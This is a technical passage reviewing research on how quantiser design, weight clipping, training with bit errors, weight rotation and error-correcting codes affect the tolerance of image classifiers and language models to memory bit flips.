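The harm from bit errors depends most on how many weights share a scale and how far the largest weight in each group exceeds the others. Neither has much effect on accuracy when there are no bit errors, so an engineer who tests only under those conditions will not notice the difference.

### Five quantisers with the same clean accuracy

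Stutz and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 5.5 million weights under five versions of an 8-bit quantiser, simulating each version's rounding during training. They then flipped bits at random, using the same 50 fault patterns for every network, and averaged the test error. Random guessing gives 90% error. From the third row down, each version adds one change to the version above it.

| Quantiser | No bit errors | $p$ = 0.1% | $p$ = 0.5% | $p$ = 1% |
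|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scale for the network | 4.6% | 90.4% | 90.7% | 90.6% |
| One scale per layer | 4.4% | 6.4% | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Plus an asymmetric range | 4.4% | 7.9% | 40.8% | 76.7% |
| Plus unsigned codes | 4.4% | 7.5% | 17.0% | 54.6% |
| Plus rounding to nearest | 4.3% | 5.5% | 11.3% | 32.1% |

The first four versions discard the fractional part of $w/\Delta$ instead of rounding. The second row is therefore max-scaling with one scale per layer, but without the rounding.

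Per-layer scales give the largest and best-explained improvement. In this network, the first few convolutional layers, some normalisation layers and the output layer have much larger weights than the others, so with a single scale, a sign-bit flip in any other layer can move a weight far outside that layer's normal range. Per-layer scales fix this and require storing one extra number per layer.

The asymmetric range raised the error at $p$ = 0.5% from 24.8% to 40.8%, even though it makes Δ slightly smaller, so each flip moves a weight slightly less. Stutz and colleagues attribute the increase to the sign bit, which no longer matches the sign of the weight when the range is off-centre. Switching to unsigned codes, by adding 127 to every signed code before storing it, reduced the error to 17.0%.

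The arithmetic does not support that explanation. A weight with the signed code 64, or 01000000, becomes −64 when its top bit flips. The unsigned code for the same weight is 64 + 127 = 191, or 10111111. Flipping its top bit leaves 63, which also decodes to 63 − 127 = −64. A top-bit flip gives the same result in both formats for every code except 0, where the jump has the same size but the opposite direction. Flips in the lower bits also cause jumps of the same size in both formats.

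The gap between 40.8% and 17.0% must therefore come from something else. The two formats truncate differently, since dropping the fraction always rounds an unsigned value down but rounds a signed value towards the middle of the range. The two networks also came from separate training runs, and there seems to be only one trained network per quantiser. At $p$ = 0.05% the order was reversed, with an error of 7.0% for unsigned codes and 6.5% for signed ones. These results are too erratic to show that unsigned codes are safer.

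The evidence on asymmetry also conflicts. An asymmetric range helped when Stutz and colleagues compared symmetric and asymmetric versions of their improved quantiser. The symmetric version, which is the closest match in their experiments to max-scaling with proper rounding, had an error of 17.1% at $p$ = 0.5% and 55.4% at $p$ = 1%, compared with 11.3% and 32.1% for the asymmetric version.

### Rounding instead of truncating

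Truncation roughly doubles the largest possible rounding error, but a network trained with it learns to compensate, so clean accuracy hardly changes. Stutz and colleagues suggest that bit errors magnify the remaining inaccuracy at test time.

At eight bits, with 2.5% of the bits flipped, rounding reduced the average error in the weights by only 2%, yet it cut the test error from 17.0% to 11.3%, which is surprising. The choice of quantiser also matters when the weights have not adapted to it. Networks trained without simulated rounding and quantised afterwards had an error of 51.8% at $p$ = 1% with the baseline quantiser and 30.6% with the improved one.

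The difference between rounding and truncation was much larger at 4 bits. Both 4-bit networks had error rates below 6% without faults. At $p$ = 0.5%, the error rate was 7.7% with rounding and 90.4% with truncation.

Bit flips alone probably didn't cause that collapse. The truncating network's error was already 90.5% when $p$ was 0.01%, a rate at which only one weight in 2,500 contains a flip, and it stayed flat as $p$ increased. A flip also moves a weight equally far whether truncation or rounding produced its code. One possible cause is that truncating a weight a second time can change its value. Dividing 3Δ by Δ in floating point can give 2.9999999, which truncation turns into 2. If the test code quantised stored weights again, many of them would move by a whole step, which is large at 4 bits. This is a guess, but it would explain the flat curve. Whatever the cause, rounding adds no computation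 when the model runs, and it can be applied to a model that is already trained.

### Limiting the largest weights during training

Stutz and colleagues use "weight clipping" to mean keeping every weight between $-w_{\max}$ and $w_{\max}$ throughout training. After each update, any weight outside this range is set to the nearest limit. Clipping in a quantiser instead cuts off large weights after training, so the network cannot adjust to the change.

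The table shows test error for two sets of 8-bit networks. The first set was trained with the symmetric quantiser. The second was trained without a quantiser, then quantised with the asymmetric one.

| Limit on the weights | Symmetric, no bit errors | Symmetric, $p$ = 1% | Quantised afterwards, no bit errors | Quantised afterwards, $p$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 55.4% | 4.3% | 30.6% |
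| 0.2 | 4.5% | 21.4% | 5.2% | 19.8% |
| 0.1 | 4.9% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 9.8% |
| 0.05 | 5.6% | 7.3% | – | – |

A limit of 0.1 removes most of the damage in both cases and raises the clean error by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The second set shows that the protection does not depend on training with simulated rounding. However, the limit must be applied during training, so the method cannot protect a model that is already trained. The limit can also be too strict. At 0.025 with the asymmetric quantiser, the clean error rose to 7.1% and the error at $p$ = 1% was higher than with a limit of 0.05.

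Some layers have larger weights than others, so a limit that barely affects one layer may severely restrict another. Stutz and colleagues therefore tried separate limits, based on each layer's range in an unclipped network. One such network had an error of 4.8% without faults and 6.5% at $p$ = 1%, both lower than with the single limit of 0.05.

Smaller weights give a smaller Δ, so each flip changes a weight by less, but a control experiment ruled this out as the reason clipping protects a network. The networks tested normalise the output of each layer, so multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the answers unchanged. When the researchers shrank an ordinary network's weights until the largest matched that of a clipped network, it became no more resistant to bit errors. A clipped network kept its resistance when they enlarged its weights to the ordinary range.

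Under max-scaling, the control's result was almost certain in advance. Multiplying every weight by a constant $c$ turns $M$ into $cM$ and Δ into $c\Delta$, so each ratio $w_i/\Delta$ stays the same. The memory therefore holds the same codes as before, and a given bit flip does the same relative damage.

Stutz and colleagues offer a different explanation. The training loss rewards confident answers, which require large differences between the network's output scores. When no single weight can be large, the network has to build those differences from many weights, so each one matters less.

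They tested this explanation with label smoothing, which trains the network towards 90% confidence instead of 100% and so reduces the pressure for large scores. With a limit of 0.15, label smoothing raised the error at $p$ = 1% from 13.1% to 29.4%, as the explanation predicts. But with a limit of 0.05, it made almost no difference (7.2% and 7.3%). A tight enough limit seems to make the network rely on many weights even when it is trained towards lower confidence.

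### The largest weight relative to the rest

This explanation has a simple counterpart in the flip arithmetic. Random flips give an 8-bit weight an expected squared error of about $1.35\,pM^2$. Divided by the average squared weight, σ², this becomes

$$1.35\,p\left(\frac{M}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

Shrinking all the weights by the same factor leaves $M/\sigma$ unchanged. Clipping during training lowers it, because the largest weights shrink while many others grow. Stutz and colleagues measure redundancy partly by $\sum_i |w_i| / \max_i |w_i|$, which is higher when the largest weight is closer in size to the others.

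We can test whether $M/\sigma$ explains the benefit of clipping. At $p$ = 1%, the researchers measured the signal-to-noise ratio of the weights as −0.7 decibels without clipping and 2.3 decibels with a clipping limit of 0.1. That 3-decibel gain halves the relative error, as halving $p$ would. If nothing else mattered, the clipped network should lose about as much accuracy at any error rate as the unclipped one loses at half that rate.

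The results for the networks quantised after training match the prediction well. Flipping 0.1% of the bits added 0.7 points to the clipped network's error, and flipping 0.05% added 0.8 points to the unclipped network's. At ten times those rates, the increases were 4.5 and 6.3 points. Most of the protection from clipping is therefore equivalent to halving the bit error rate. The improvement from 30.6% to 9.8% looks much larger because the unclipped network's error rises steeply between $p$ = 0.5% and $p$ = 1%.

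Results for weight decay, a common training method that pulls all weights towards zero without specifically targeting the largest, further support this. With the best version Stutz and colleagues found, the error at $p$ = 1% was 37.6%, slightly worse than the 32.1% without weight decay.

Rahaman and Bhunia reached a similar result with a different method, LEAN, which trains an already trained network for ten more epochs (passes through the training data) with two extra penalties. The range penalty applies to weights larger than the 99th percentile of their layer, $q_{99}$. The tail penalty lowers the gradients of the 1% of weights where a bit flip would do the most damage.

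In an 8-bit, max-scaled ResNet-18, the range penalty alone cut the share of weights above a fixed danger threshold from 1% to 0.13%. The tail penalty alone, at the same strength, cut it to 0.87%, and using both cut it to 0.11%. Adding the tail penalty to the range penalty also reduced the damage from the 100 most harmful sign-bit flips by about a quarter. So the tail penalty is a useful addition, but most of the improvement comes from making $M$ smaller relative to the other weights.

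The method should help a layer only if the layer has outliers to remove. Rahaman and Bhunia point out that the range penalty can reduce a layer's flip size by at most a factor of $M/q_{99}$. In the ResNet-18's first layer this ratio is 1.7, the lowest in the network, and 92% of the layer's dangerous weights stayed above the threshold, while the deeper layers ended up with none.

LEAN takes about 1.5 times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning and requires training data. It lowered clean accuracy by at most half a percentage point across nine image classifiers. LEAN only partly protects against chosen bit flips. After 10 flips, the ResNet-18 trained with LEAN still scored 81%, about twice the original's score, but after 50 both were at chance. The results for language models are preliminary. Rounding did less damage to Llama-3.2-1B after LEAN, with 4-bit perplexity falling from 21.4 to 18.9,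 but 10 chosen flips still destroyed the 8-bit version.

The damage from bit errors also depends on how the network normalises its layers' outputs, not only on the ratio of $M$ to the other weights. Stutz and colleagues used group normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs with statistics from the current image. The more common batch normalisation uses averages saved during training, which no longer fit once bit errors change the outputs. With batch normalisation and the same quantiser, the error at $p$ = 0.5% rose from 11.3% to 52.5%, then fell to 9.6% when they recalculated the statistics from the test images.

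### Training with bit errors

A network can also learn to tolerate bit flips if they occur during training. In Stutz and colleagues' random bit error training, each step runs the network once with its normal rounded weights and once with random bits flipped in the codes. The program combines the gradients from both runs and updates the full-precision master copy of the weights. Bit errors start only after the loss has fallen below a set value, because a network trained with them from the beginning may never learn anything.

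Combining this with weight clipping gives an extra benefit that grows with the error rate. The table shows the test error for networks with a clipping limit of 0.1.

| Network | $p$ = 0.5% | $p$ = 1% | $p$ = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, clipping only | 7.0% | 8.9% | 12.2% |
| 8-bit, trained with 1% errors | 6.4% | 7.4% | 8.7% |
| 4-bit, clipping only | 7.7% | 10.6% | 15.8% |
| 4-bit, trained with 1% errors | 7.0% | 8.3% | 9.8% |

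Training with errors works differently from clipping. Without a weight limit, it gave the weight distribution longer tails, which increases Δ and makes each bit flip change a weight by more. Used alone, it preserved the network's confidence slightly less well than clipping did.

The bit errors used in training have to be random, because a network trained on the fixed pattern of failed memory cells measured on one chip may not withstand other patterns. A clipped network trained this way at $p$ = 2.5% had an error of 7.4% on its own pattern but 61.6% on random ones. Without clipping, such a network had a higher error on the same chip at a bit error rate of 1% (14.1%) than at 2.5% (7.9%), even though the faults at the lower rate were a subset of those it had trained on. Raising a device's voltage, which reduces bit errors, could therefore make the network less accurate.

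The second run should double the training time, but it tripled it because the researchers had not optimised their bit-flipping code. The trained network runs as fast as any other. They also found a version that needs no quantiser during training and instead replaces randomly chosen weights with random values inside the allowed range. One such network, quantised afterwards, had errors of 6.6% at eight bits and 6.9% at four with $p$ = 1%. Most of this robustness came from its per-layer weight limits, since a similar network with only those limits had errors of 6.9% and 7.2%.

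Models tolerate fewer bit errors on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes compared with CIFAR-10's ten, flipping 0.1% of the bits raised the error by more than three percentage points even with both methods. On a 200-class set of small images, training with bit errors helped less than on CIFAR-10.

These methods also give limited protection against bit flips chosen by an adversary. Stutz and colleagues let an adversary flip 320 bits and recorded the worst result from 80 attempts. The CIFAR-10 network without clipping ended at 91.2% error. Clipping at 0.05 reduced this to 60.8%, and adding training with random errors reduced it to 33.9%. Training on chosen flips instead of random ones gave 26.2%. With 640 flips, every network had an error above 77%.

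### Changing the scale of a finished model

Retraining is often impossible, especially for someone who has downloaded a large language model. The simplest alternative is to set Δ from a high quantile of the absolute weights instead of their maximum. For Gaussian weights with $M$ = 4σ, the 99th percentile is about 2.6σ, so each bit flip changes a weight by about a third less, and the squared error falls by a factor of 2.4. The quantiser then clips the 1% of weights beyond that point.

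Rahaman and Bhunia set the scale from the 99th percentile for the 3-, 4- and 6-bit weights in their mixed-width models. They state that this made the change from a flipped bit two to four times smaller, which suggests that many groups contained large outliers. Together with a new choice of which weights get eight bits, it lowered the accuracy of an ImageNet ResNet-50 from 77.2% to 71.8%. Scaling this way could harm a language model far more, since clipping a few large weights probably ruined the 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B described earlier.

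A related method turns out to be one that max-scaling already includes. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024), in *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling*, start from a fixed 8-bit grid that runs from −2 to 1.984 in steps of 1/64. If a layer's largest weight is 0.5, it uses only a quarter of this range, but a sign-bit flip still moves a weight by 2. They therefore multiply the layer by

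$$c = \frac{t}{\max|W|}$$

before storing it, and divide by $c$ after reading it back. With $t$ = 1.97, the effective step is $M/126$, almost identical to max-scaling's $M/127$.

The experiments therefore show how much a model can gain from max-scaling instead of a fixed grid. At $p$ = 0.01%, a ResNet-50 scored 14.4% with $t$ = 1 and 68.8% with $t$ = 1.97, compared with 72.3% without errors. According to the formula, the only difference is that flips are about twice as large when $t$ = 1. AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-169 gained between 31 and 52 points.

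The method works on finished models but adds a division for every weight. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh also tried a single correction at the network's output. This suits networks with ReLUs, but it lowered the clean accuracy of a floating-point AlexNet from 56.6% to 54.1%. A max-scaled model needs no extra step because it already multiplies by Δ.

### Rotating a language model's weights

The damage from a flip also depends on the input that the weight multiplies. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, traced severe failures in the small language model OPT-125M to weights attached to a single input channel. That channel's values reached about 6, while those of nearby channels usually stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. A flip in one of these weights can therefore change the output at least 30 times as much as the same flip in a weight on a typical nearby channel.

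Their method spreads such values over many channels. If $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix, meaning that $QQ^\top$ is the identity, then a layer's output is

$$XW = (XQ)(Q^\top W)$$

The software calculates $Q^\top W$ once, rounds the result to eight bits and stores it. When the model runs, it multiplies the inputs by $Q$, so the layer computes the same function apart from the rounding. A value of 6 in $W$ can become 512 values of about 0.27, because spreading a value evenly over several positions divides its size by the square root of the number of positions.

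Liu and Chen flipped random bits at $p$ = 0.03% in four language models, with 1,000 runs per model, and counted a run as a failure if perplexity exceeded 100. Each run on Qwen2.5-7B flipped about 15.7 million bits. Without rotation, this model failed in 3.4% of runs, and its worst perplexity was about 32,500. The other three failed in 0.1% or 0.2% of runs. With rotation, no run failed, and the worst perplexity for Qwen2.5-7B was 8.43.

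The flip formula helps explain why rotation removes the worst failures. With intact scales, the expected squared error in a neuron's output is roughly proportional to $\Delta^2\sum_i x_i^2$. An orthogonal rotation preserves $\sum_i x_i^2$, so if Δ stays the same, it leaves this average unchanged but replaces a few enormous errors with many moderate ones. Rotation can also lower $M$ by spreading out unusually large weights, as in the rounding experiments described earlier, so part of the protection may come from a smaller Δ.

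Liu and Chen adjust the amount of mixing for each channel, mixing the channels with the largest values most. This gave no advantage against random errors. An ordinary Hadamard rotation, designed to improve low-bit accuracy, also had no failures and a worst perplexity of 8.39 on Qwen2.5-7B.

The adjustment did help some small models against deliberately chosen bit flips. OPT-125M reached a perplexity of 100 after 79 flips with the adjusted rotation and 40 with the ordinary one. The unprotected versions of all eight models tested reached that perplexity after between 2 and 18 flips. With either rotation, five of the eight stayed at or below a perplexity of 100 for all 100 flips of the test.

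This is probably the most useful option for a language model that is already trained. It needs no further training, only a set of sample texts to measure the channels. For four models on a large data-centre processor, it increased storage by 0.1% to 0.6%, the time to read a prompt by 5% to 14%, and the time to generate a token by 0.5% to 10%. But Liu and Chen flipped bits only in the integer weights. A corrupted scale, normalisation weight or stored rotation setting could still ruin the model.

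### Error-correcting codes

Error-correcting codes repair flipped bits instead of making them less harmful, so they also work on finished models. They require extra parity bits and computation to decode. Most of the benefit comes from protecting the highest bits, because in an 8-bit weight the top two account for 94% of the expected squared error from random flips, and the top four for 99.6%.

Rahaman and Bhunia therefore protect only the top four bits of selected weights. Their error-correcting code adds 84 parity bits to every 43 data bits and can correct up to 12 errors in each 127-bit block. Covering 1% of the weights takes parity bits equal to only 0.9% of the model's weight bits. They store the parity bits in the lowest bits of weights that hardly affect the output, so the model does not grow. Choosing the weights requires gradients from sample data, but no retraining.

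Reducing outliers first means the error-correcting code needs much less parity. Rahaman and Bhunia calculated that, to lose no accuracy after 25 chosen bit flips, an ordinary ResNet-18 needs parity equal to 18% of its weight bits, while one trained with a mild setting of LEAN needs 4.8%. When the code covered only the most damaging 1% of the weights, a network trained with a stronger setting scored 95% after 300 chosen flips, and the ordinary one scored 17%. With only the range penalty, the score was 77%, so the tail penalty made a clear difference here. These figures assume that the adversary cannot put more than 12 errors into one block before the hardware corrects them.

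Other codes store their parity in bits that the weights do not use. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh describe one that can correct two errors in every 64 bits. It uses a fixed 8-bit grid, where weights smaller than 0.5 in magnitude leave two of the high bits free. Max-scaling removes much of this free space because it scales each group so that its largest weight fills the range. But in a Gaussian group with $M$ = 4σ, about 95% of the weights are still smaller than $M/2$ in magnitude, so the bit below their sign bit only repeats the sign and could hold parity instead. The few larger weights would need separate treatment.
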